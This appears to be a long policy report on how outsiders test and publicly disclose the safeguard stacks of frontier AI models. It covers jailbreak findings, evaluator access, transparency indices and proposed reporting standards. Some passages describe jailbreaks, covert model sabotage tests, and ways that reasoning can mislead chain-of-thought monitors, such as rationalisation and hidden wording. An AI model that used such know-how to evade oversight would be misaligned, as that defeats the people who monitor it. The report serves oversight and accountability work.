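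Grey-box access is less useful for checking coverage. The private teams' endpoint copied the product, so their tests could not show whether every customer had the same safeguards. UK AISI had a related problem with GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, OpenAI updated the safeguards after the institute reported a universal jailbreak, but a configuration issue kept the institute from verifying the final version. OpenAI said its own external red-teaming had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* objected that this left the public relying on OpenAI's word.

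### What SecureBio's tests could show

SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release with OpenAI's biological filters turned off, so most of its results apply to the model alone, not the full stack. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol scores 68% on a test of biological knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, about nine percentage points higher than GPT-5.5. Turning off filters is common in capability tests. UK AISI turns off developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most a model can do, and notes that the public doesn't get models with the classifiers off.

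SecureBio also tested a version of Sol with neither filters nor trained refusals. On one hazardous task, that version did better than any model SecureBio had tested before, while the version meant for launch refused. Because the filters were off during the assessment, the refusal presumably came from Sol's training. Published comparisons of a model with and without a single safeguard layer are rare, and this one covers only one task.

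SecureBio tested the safeguards themselves after OpenAI released Sol to a limited group of trusted organisations on June 26. On SecureBio's BioTIER test, Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best systems refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. OpenAI's own biology figures look much better, at above 94% for both the model and the monitor.

The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. SecureBio and OpenAI may define "high-risk" differently, and a model can respond safely without refusing. OpenAI may also have changed the safeguards between the limited release and the general launch in July. Still, a customer who had seen only OpenAI's figures would probably have expected more than 66%.

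### What reached the public

The table compares each group's access to GPT-5.6 with what the public learned about the safeguards.

| Outsider | Access | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Reasoner's chain of thought, policy wording, live labels | One paragraph in OpenAI's card, with no success rates |
| Four private red teams | Reasoner's chain of thought, live labels | OpenAI's statement that it mitigated all their findings |
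| SecureBio | Sol without biological filters, then the released system | SecureBio's own report, with scores and methods |

The public learned the least from the testers who saw the most of the safeguards. Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI reports UK AISI's capability results in detail, including a score of 95.0% on expert-level hacking tasks, with a margin of 9.8 points, but it gives no comparable number for the institute's safeguard tests.

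Developers can easily justify keeping a jailbreak's method secret, but publishing its success rate would help attackers much less. OpenAI has published a success rate from a government test before. It reported in its 2025 post that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that worked about half the time.

For Claude and Gemini, the outside work published in 2026 mostly concerns AI agents that the companies use internally. METR's *Updates* page lists a three-week test of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring, published in March, and a similar test of OpenAI's, published in October. Both found new vulnerabilities. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot study of the risk from agents inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to the evaluators'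 conclusions. This helps readers judge how far to trust a redacted report, but the study wasn't about the filters that screen customers' requests to Gemini or Claude.

### Which level of audit would confirm a stack's composition?

In their January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous checking of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

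AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. At this end of the scale, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

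AAL-2 is probably the lowest level that could confirm a stack's composition. An AAL-1 auditor could test the safeguards a company presented, but might not learn about traffic that bypasses them. In the case of Anthropic's contractor gap, an auditor who tested Claude through the public API could have found the biological-weapons classifiers working normally, because the fault lay in a flag meant for internal use. An auditor who could inspect the company's configurations and interview its engineers would have had a better chance of finding the fault. An AAL-2 auditor would still have to assume that the records were honest, and only AAL-4 would rule out a company showing auditors one stack and running another.

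Any such confirmation would also need a way to expire. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding automatically if any of them stops holding. They would combine periodic deep reviews with automated checks for changes in API behaviour and configuration. For example, an auditor could confirm that a probe screens all API traffic, then withdraw that finding when the developer replaces the model the probe reads.

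### What the embedded evaluators can examine

Illinois won't require audits until 2028, so for now these checks depend on voluntary arrangements. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On October 15, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in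 AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise those redactions publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

Anthropic says evaluators' access should extend to training and safeguards (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a French news report). METR's team could therefore probably find out which classifiers and probes Anthropic runs. But customer data is off limits, so the team probably can't read real conversations to see what the classifiers miss. Model architecture is generally off limits too, partly because evaluators may also work with Anthropic's competitors.

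OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. The table shows what evaluators at both companies examine and the main limits on their work.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended | Early stage; less access and weaker publication rights than METR |
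| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; restrictions on using what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader test of monitors awaits agreement |
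| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to check the two-tier monitor that screens customers' requests. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, limits the first assessments to alignment and safeguards "for models during training and internal use". Apollo's findings could still be relevant to deployed systems, because OpenAI modelled Astra's misalignment monitor on the one it uses internally.

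Critics argue that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's team also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

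By early December, the embedded evaluators had started work, but the public had learned nothing new from them about the filters around Claude or ChatGPT. In October and November, METR published reviews of the misalignment and automated research sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report.

### The auditors in the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement, comes closer to addressing which safeguards make up the stack. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29. Each company agreed to work with an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether its "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. These include controls that monitor deployed models for cyber, biological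 and chemical risks. An auditor who took this wording literally would have to find out which safeguards are running and whether they work.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord lets each company choose its own auditor and sets no common testing method. The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board, and the accord includes no promise to publish the report.

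Most of this was still a plan in early December. After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. OpenAI says its four assessors support its commitments under the accord (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), but their first assessments leave out the customer-facing misuse filters.

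Outsiders may learn no more from the government's checks. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release. Only the companies that might take part in the voluntary process would know the details.

### Can evaluators speak freely about a company that lets them in?

An evaluator who needs a developer's money or permission has reasons to avoid offending it. Anthropic pays directly for Accenture's evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with the firm, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

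Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure on an assessor. METR's *Featured Research* page says that METR takes no compensation for this work, but that companies have provided access and tokens (free use of their models). A developer can also control access in less visible ways. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of an assessor's team and chooses which of its staff they may speak to.

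Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says all three broke its rules on sensitive information (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*). Whoever is right, colleagues who believe the two employees will probably tell evaluators less.

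METR's record is the best reply. To review one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) then published its view that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The criticism didn't end the relationship, since five months later Anthropic gave METR the closest access it has announced for any evaluator. SecureBio also published Sol's 66% refusal rate in the post where it thanked OpenAI for the opportunity to test.

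Some agreements also let evaluators reveal where a company has limited them. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

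These examples show that evaluators can publish unfavourable conclusions, though readers can't see any criticism that evaluators kept to themselves. The objection applies more strongly to details about the safeguards. UK AISI is a government body, and its unflattering finding on GPT-5.6 was made public, but readers still don't know which layers the jailbreaks got past or how often each one failed. The institute's access probably let it work out much of this. What the public learns about a stack therefore depends at least as much on the terms of publication as on who pays the evaluator.

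## How do transparency indices score the disclosure of safeguards?

Customers who can't audit a developer and won't read a 217-page safety report may look up the company's score in an index. An index breaks a broad quality such as transparency into many small questions, called indicators, and combines the answers. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the first edition of a project based at Stanford University, describes its indicators as "concrete, specific, and decidable". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which relies more on expert judgement and grades companies' safety practices as well as their openness.

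### How documents become a score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the Stanford index, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, wrote reports that addressed each indicator for their flagship model. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, from official public sources. Two researchers then independently scored each company 1 or 0 on each indicator and settled any disagreements by discussion. The companies then saw their scores and had a week to give a first response. Each clarified or corrected about 19 answers, which raised the average score by almost ten points. Every indicator counts equally, so the final score is the number of points out of 100.

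For the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies until June 3, mostly from public documents. It also sent the companies a survey, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta answered and xAI did not. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence, which was organised under 37 indicators in six domains. Each expert graded whole domains, not single indicators, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

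The table shows the results for five developers. The first three rows count points in the groups of Stanford indicators closest to safeguards.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford: model mitigations (of 5) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stanford: downstream mitigations (of 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Stanford: acceptable use policy (of 5) | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
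| Stanford: overall (of 100) | 35 | 46 | 41 | 31 | 14 |
| AI Safety Index: Safety Frameworks | C+ | B- | C | C- | D |
| AI Safety Index: Current Harms | C | B- | C | D- | F |
| AI Safety Index: Existential Safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| AI Safety Index: overall | C | C+ | C | D+ | F |

These scores are older than the most detailed documents described in earlier sections. The Stanford researchers assessed OpenAI's o3, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 and Grok 3. The AI Safety Index covers evidence only up to five weeks before OpenAI published its GPT-5.6 card.

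A company's total score may not reflect how much it discloses about safeguards. IBM has the highest Stanford score, 95, but earned 13 of the 15 points in the first three groups, one fewer than Anthropic. Anthropic's total is less than half of IBM's, largely because it discloses little about its training data and earned no points for disclosing its computing resources. OpenAI also scored higher than Google in these groups, 12 to 11, but Google has the higher total.

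### Which indicators concern deployed safeguards?

Even those 15 indicators include several about other matters, such as preventing the theft of model weights. Five of the Stanford index's 100 indicators come closest to the safeguards that run on live traffic:

- Internal product and service mitigations: whether the developer discloses "downstream mitigations against adversarial attacks" for its own products.
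- External developer mitigations: whether it offers "built-in or recommended mitigations" against such attacks to other companies that build on its model.
- Enterprise mitigations: whether it discloses "additional or specialized mitigations" for business customers.
- Enforcement process: which methods it uses "to enforce the acceptable use policy", its rules on what people may do with the model.
- Enforcement frequency: whether the developer publishes statistics on that enforcement.

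The indicators in the "model mitigations" group cover "post-training mitigations implemented when developing the model". Post-training is the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to refuse. Taken literally, that wording covers trained refusal but not the classifiers around the model. The one indicator on how well mitigations work is in this group, so a company could earn the point by reporting refusal rates alone. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM earned it.

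In the AI Safety Index, the closest indicator is Risk Treatment, which covers "containment, deployment safeguards, and affirmative safety assurance". It belongs to the Safety Frameworks domain, where experts judge published frontier frameworks. These frameworks need not describe any particular set of safeguards. The domain's structure, which separates risk treatment from risk identification, analysis and governance, comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ranking of these frameworks, most recently updated in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute also used SaferAI's evidence, but its own panel did the grading.

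Two other indicators in the AI Safety Index cover narrower protections, namely stopping customers from disabling safeguards through fine-tuning and monitoring models that a company uses internally. Neither indicator has its own published grade.

Deployed safeguards have little effect on either index's overall score. The five indicators listed above make up 5% of the Stanford score. Risk Treatment is one of four indicators in one of the AI Safety Index's six domains, so it would determine about 4% of a company's overall grade if indicators and domains were weighted equally.

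### Could a developer get full marks and keep a probe secret?

The table compares both indices with the eight facts that make up a stack's composition, using the short definitions of the indicators. The Stanford index also has fuller notes for graders, which could be stricter.

| Fact | Stanford index | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | In general terms | In general terms, under Risk Treatment |
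| Type | Only as a method of enforcement | Not specified |
| Domains covered | Only for post-training mitigations | Not specified |
| Products and users covered | Partly, through three separate indicators | Not specified |
| Trigger and threshold | Not covered | Not covered |
| Action taken | Only as a method of enforcement | Not specified |
| Measured performance | Only for post-training mitigations | Benchmark results, not separated by layer |
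| Share of the work done | Not covered | Not covered |

The Stanford index's "risk thresholds" indicator concerns the level of risk at which a company would hold back a model, not the score at which a detector fires.

Under these definitions, a developer could earn every Stanford point for safeguards without revealing that it runs an activation probe. It could describe its classifiers, list its penalties for misuse and publish refusal rates. Google had already earned all five points for downstream mitigations when Kramár and colleagues revealed Gemini's probes in January 2026, so announcing them earlier could not have raised its score in that group.

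In the AI Safety Index, an expert could give a company credit for disclosing a probe, but the indicator summaries don't require the expert to do so. Readers couldn't tell from a domain grade whether the probe had affected it.

A developer can also describe its safeguards well and still score poorly. One Stanford indicator requires a company to publish the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its tests of its mitigations. No company earned that point, and for tests of jailbreaks, publishing the prompts could help attackers. Information scattered over many documents is also easy to miss. When Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to search for Anthropic's disclosures, it found more relevant information than the human team on 13 indicators, ten of them in the part of the index about how people use the model. The researchers added the relevant information to Anthropic's report,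 but they might miss such information from a company whose documents are less accessible.

In the AI Safety Index, good disclosure can't make up for safeguards that the expert panel considers too weak. The Future of Life Institute names Anthropic's constitutional classifiers as a constructive attempt at existential safety, but the panel judged the industry's attempts "entirely inadequate". Anthropic got a D+ for existential safety, although it has published more technical detail on its classifiers than any other developer discussed here has on theirs.

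### A worked case: OpenAI's account of enforcement

For the 2024 Stanford index, OpenAI quoted its GPT-4 system card to describe how it enforced its usage policies. It used human reviewers alongside machine-learning classifiers and fixed rules, and staff investigated unusual API traffic. Users who repeatedly broke the policies could be warned, suspended or banned. Of the eight facts, the passage gives the existence and type of several safeguards, the action they lead to and part of what triggers them, but not their thresholds or performance.

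Wan and colleagues found much less about enforcement in the card for o3, the model they assessed in 2025. The one statement they quote from it is that the model can refuse to use its image generator if a prompt may violate OpenAI's policies. They treat the change as a regression, and readers of the newer card did lose information. But the reduced disclosure is weak evidence about the safeguards themselves, since OpenAI had probably not switched off the classifiers it described a year earlier.

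In the GPT-5.6 card of July 2026, OpenAI restored most of the missing description and added the recall table and descriptions of the two-tier monitor and the activation classifiers. If the Stanford researchers scored this card with the 2025 indicators, OpenAI might gain a point for its enforcement process. It could gain nothing for downstream mitigations, because it already had all five points for o3. The scores in that group would be the same for a card with almost nothing about classifiers and one that describes them at length.

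### Do indices change what companies publish?

In the second Stanford edition, the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when the researchers first asked companies to write their own reports. Some of the rise came from this new method, but those companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

The effect did not last for most companies. The average fell to about 41 in 2025, and of the nine companies scored in both years, seven scored lower. Stanford University (2025) cautions that the criteria had changed, with only nine of the 100 indicators staying exactly the same. Even on those nine, some companies disclosed less. For example, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according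 to the project's summary page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025).

Some companies respond strongly to being scored. IBM raised its score from 64 to 95, and almost all its answers copied the format of the researchers' sample answers. The largest developers seem less interested in a high score. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid the bottom but have little reason to aim for the top.

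The closest evidence that an index has increased disclosure about safeguards concerns the theft of model weights. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they prevent it, and Wan and colleagues say their index prompted some of these disclosures. An earlier study by some of the same researchers looked at 16 companies that had promised the White House such protections and found nothing public on the subject from 11 of them. The two studies cover different companies, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

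The AI Safety Index gives less reason to think that grades change behaviour. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, which share 35 indicators, Meta rose from D to D+, OpenAI fell from C+ to C, and xAI fell from D to F. Anthropic and Google kept their grades. Several companies published fuller frontier frameworks during this period, but the Future of Life Institute notes that legal deadlines in the US and the EU were approaching. Those deadlines are a more likely cause than the grades, since companies can ignore a low grade more easily than a fine.

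### Can readers trust the scores?

The Stanford reports have become longer, and critics could say that companies get higher scores just by writing more. Wan and colleagues attribute the added length largely to their own requests for self-contained answers, and argue that the longer answers also address what each indicator requires more directly. They have also made some indicators stricter, and no longer give a company a point for merely saying that its model is capable of "text generation".

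Scores depend heavily on the effort companies put into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled. Companies can add new information when they write their own reports, and secretive companies may also be less likely to take part. To separate these effects, the researchers looked at six indicators that depend on publicly available information, such as a change log. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these indicators, and the others averaged 3.5. Companies that wrote their own reports therefore do seem more open, but the difference is much smaller than in the total scores.

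A second problem is that the indices mix what companies do with what they disclose. The Stanford index gives points for releasing a model's weights and for running a public bug bounty, which are practices. Wan and colleagues distinguish openness about weights from transparency and point out that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta release weights but score low. Releasing weights therefore isn't enough for a high score, but it still adds a point to a total meant to measure disclosure.

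The AI Safety Index deliberately grades disclosure and practice together, because its experts have to judge practice from whatever companies reveal. The Future of Life Institute concedes that this makes poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor safety work. It also has to assume that official reports are true. xAI's low grades could therefore reflect missing safeguards, missing documents or both. A company can also get high marks despite gaps it hasn't disclosed. Anthropic earned full marks for downstream mitigations in 2025 while its biological-weapons classifiers were not running on millions of contractor chats. Anthropic hadn't disclosed this yet, so the graders couldn't have known.

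The Stanford index's indicators leave fairly little to the graders' own judgement. The two researchers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 initial scores. The average score before companies replied was about 31, and two people giving points at random at that rate would agree about 57% of the time. Readers may still worry about conflicts of interest, because the Stanford institute that houses the project has partnerships with Google and IBM. The researchers disclose these partnerships and say they did not affect the scores.

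Experts on the AI Safety Index panel have far more discretion. Suppose two of them agree that a company deserves a 4.0 for Risk Treatment and a 1.0 for each of the other three indicators in the Safety Frameworks domain. If one weights all four equally, the company averages 1.75, a C-, but if the other gives Risk Treatment half the total weight, it averages 2.5, a C+. The Future of Life Institute defends this freedom as a way to use the experts' knowledge, but acknowledges that it makes grades less consistent. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

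## What would a standard disclosure of deployed safeguards contain?

An index grades what companies have already published. A reporting standard sets out in advance what they should publish and in what form. Deployed safeguards have no such standard yet. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from a research organisation that studies AI governance, finds no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or how they compare across models. It makes seven recommendations towards one. Five other proposals cover parts of the problem:

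- The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* comes with a "lightweight template" of questions for developers who are assessing their safeguards.
- McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities.
- Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, propose the Hazard-Aware System Card, a machine-readable record that developers update with each version of a system. They work at the software company Red Hat.
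- Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list what developers should disclose about the models they use for their own research and operations.
- Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose five indicators of whether monitors can still rely on a model's chain of thought.

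### What a recall figure needs beside it

STREAM covers tests of what a model can do, but many of its criteria would apply equally well to tests of a classifier. A developer has to state how many questions the test contained, which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active, how uncertain the result is, and what happened under alternative conditions. Graders can score a report without the company's help, giving one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares STREAM with three model reports published before the standard.

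OpenAI's recall table for GPT-5.6 would do badly on these criteria. The missing test size alone makes its figures hard to interpret. If the test cases were a random sample, the margin of error would be roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) / number of cases)

For the card's 94.8% recall in biology, this gives about 4.4 percentage points either way with 100 cases, but only 1.4 with 1,000.

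Whether safeguards were active matters in both kinds of test. McCaslin and colleagues warn that testing a model only with its safeguards on can make it look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. SecureBio follows an evaluators' standard, AEF-1, that addresses this. It tests versions as close as possible to the deployed one, safeguards included, and also asks for versions without safety filters or safety fine-tuning. Comparing the results shows how much the safeguards achieve together.

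A combined test result doesn't show which layer of safeguards achieved it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) explains why developers test safeguards both separately and together. Separate tests locate a weak component, while combined tests can reveal failures in how components interact, even when each works alone. UK AISI accepts red-teaming of either the whole set or individual components as evidence, so a company could follow its advice and still publish only a combined result.

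GovAI's recommendations would fill two other gaps. Developers would report results on shared benchmarks, with false positive rates on harmless prompts, for each major deployment configuration rather than once per model. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would therefore need separate entries, even though they share the same weights. Developers would also report how well a model performs after someone bypasses its safeguards, which matters because some jailbreaks make a model much less capable.

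### Five indicators for monitors that read reasoning

Davies and Bearman treat chain-of-thought monitoring as a sequence of five conditions, each of which has to hold for the next to matter. They chose an indicator for each condition from 21 candidates, using scores they describe as partly a matter of judgement. They then checked the latest disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026.

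| Indicator | What it measures | What developers would disclose | Who discloses it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party access and architecture | Whether the model still writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for hard problems | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders | All three, partly |
| Naturalness | Whether a person can follow the reasoning | Average legibility from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) | All three, partly; Google uses this kind of score |
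| Faithfulness | Whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer | Scores on tests for three kinds of failure, before and after post-training | All three, partly; Google only in separate research |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour the monitor misses | Share of harmful behaviours that escape it, and how the tested monitor differs from the production one | All three, partly |
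| Uplift | How much reading the reasoning helps | Results for monitors that see only actions, only reasoning, or everything | All three, fully |

Faithfulness needs several tests because reasoning can mislead a monitor in three ways. First, a model may settle on an answer and then invent reasons for it. To detect this, testers plant a cue that influences the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Second, the model may need to produce the text to compute the answer, even though the words don't describe that computation. Testers check for this by altering the reasoning and seeing whether performance falls as expected. Third, the model may hide information in its choice of words. Testers reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning, and a drop in performance suggests that the original wording contained hidden information.

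Uplift, the increase in a monitor's catch rate when it can read a model's reasoning as well as see its actions, is easier to calculate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor catches 60 of 100 sabotage attempts when it sees only actions and 80 when it also reads the reasoning, an uplift of 20 percentage points. For the next model, the uplift could fall to two points because the reasoning has become less useful to the monitor (60 and 62) or because monitoring of actions has improved (78 and 80). Readers therefore need both catch rates as well as the difference.

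Davies and Bearman argue that developers could report the full set of indicators, because at least one company has reported each one. Their audit weakens this argument, since uplift is the only indicator on which any company gets full marks. A "partial" mark may mean that a company covered a single domain, published only a summary, or put the result in a research paper.

The detection indicator would be especially useful for deployed stacks. For example, if OpenAI stated how Astra's tested and production monitors differ, readers could judge how far the card's results apply to the monitor used on customers' agents. Davies and Bearman's five indicators don't include whether a monitor covers all relevant traffic, so a company could complete them all for a monitor that runs on half its products.

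### Safeguards on models used inside the company

Charnock and colleagues sort their proposed disclosures into four categories and weigh the benefit of each against its risks.

| Category | Examples | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; benchmark scores | Outsiders can follow the pace of progress and the danger it brings | Competitors learn research plans and may speed up |
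| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human steering | Outsiders can judge how serious an accident could be | Competitors learn about workflows; regulators or the public may object |
| Safety mitigations | Monitors, probes and classifiers; attempts to defeat them | Outsiders get assurance and can point out weaknesses | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn what to evade |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to bad behaviour | Outsiders can judge whether the company has considered the main threats | Companies may examine themselves less closely to avoid finding bad news |

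They single out four disclosures as valuable and low in risk. Two directly concern safeguards: which mitigations are in place, and which behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond. The other two are how the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public models, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.

The questions about mitigations and responses would carry over easily to customer-facing models. A developer would name its probes and classifiers, describe how it tried to defeat them, and state what happens after one of them flags something. Charnock and colleagues give mixed advice on how much detail to make public. They call a list of mitigations low-risk, but elsewhere they warn that naming specific monitors or classifiers could expose weaknesses, and they recommend high-level summaries. If a summary mentioned only "layered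 monitoring", readers would learn almost nothing about what the safeguards consist of.

### Keeping the record up to date

The Hazard-Aware System Card is the most useful proposal for tracking changes. Sidhpurwala and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional health chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice when users frame questions around celebrity wellness trends. The safety team gives the flaw an identifier, ASH-2025-0142, modeled on the CVE numbers used for software vulnerabilities. Engineers then change the instructions of the model that checks medical queries and add a line to the chatbot's system prompt. The company publishes version 1.3 of the card, which records the date, the flaw and the safeguards that changed. The sample entry omits how often the trick still works, so a real entry would also need test results.

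Software would generate most of the card. Each time engineers build or deploy the system, a program would copy guardrail versions and thresholds from the configuration files, check that the card has the required fields, and sign it. The company can use the same data to produce a full internal version and a shorter public one. It could also automatically block any release that would revert a guardrail to an older version.

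Such a system might have exposed Anthropic's contractor gap sooner, but only if someone had configured the program to read the setting that caused the gap.

### Where the proposals agree and conflict

Most of the proposals would give trusted outsiders more information than the public, and most expect developers to reassess their safeguards or update their reports over time. They disagree about whether developers should all use the same tests. GovAI wants shared benchmarks so that readers can compare developers. Davies and Bearman let developers choose their methods, partly to make the indicators harder to game, although they also complain that different methods prevent comparison. Requiring one shared test and one of the developer's choice would keep some of the comparability and some of the protection against gaming.

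Researchers also disagree about where the information belongs. McCaslin and colleagues give credit only for what appears in a single document, so that readers don't have to search. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report, because a report tied to a model's release could miss internal uses unrelated to that model. A single page that always describes the current safeguards, with old versions preserved, would satisfy both.

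The proposals also differ on who decides what to withhold. Charnock and colleagues leave that decision to developers for now. Under STREAM, a company can omit a sensitive detail without losing marks if it gives the detail to an independent party, which provides a statement about it. STREAM's rule is better, because a company that decides alone can withhold embarrassing facts along with dangerous ones.

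The table compares the proposals with the eight facts that make up a stack's composition.

| Fact | Closest match | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | List of planned safeguards (UK AISI) | Confirmation that each one is running |
| Type | Monitoring techniques such as probes or classifiers (Charnock and colleagues) | The same for customer-facing models |
| Domains covered | Safeguards matched to each hazard (Sidhpurwala and colleagues) | A common list of domains |
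| Products and users covered | A report for each major configuration (GovAI) | Minor products and temporary exemptions |
| Trigger and threshold | Guardrail versions and thresholds (Sidhpurwala and colleagues) | Public access to the thresholds |
| Action taken | Planned responses to bad behaviour (Charnock and colleagues) | What filters on customers' requests do after a flag |
| Measured performance | Shared benchmarks with false positive rates (GovAI) | Domains other than biology |
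| Share of the work done | None | Results with each layer switched off |

No proposal covers how much each safeguard contributes to the overall protection. STREAM's criterion on alternative test conditions comes close, but a company could satisfy it by changing the prompts instead of the safeguards. Uplift measures how much one source of information contributes to one monitor, so it can't show how much that monitor adds to trained refusal or to a classifier.

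### A composite template

The template below combines the most useful fields. "Regulator" includes an independent evaluator with secure access. The template assigns fields to readers based on a judgement about which facts would help attackers most.

| Field | Source | Who sees it | When to update it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Each safeguard running, with its type and version | UK AISI; Sidhpurwala and colleagues | Public | When the stack changes |
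| 2. Harms it covers and attackers it should stop | UK AISI | Public | When the stack changes |
| 3. Products and access tiers covered | GovAI | Public; regulator only for exemptions that attackers could still exploit | When the stack changes |
| 4. Action after a flag | Charnock and colleagues | Public | When the stack changes |
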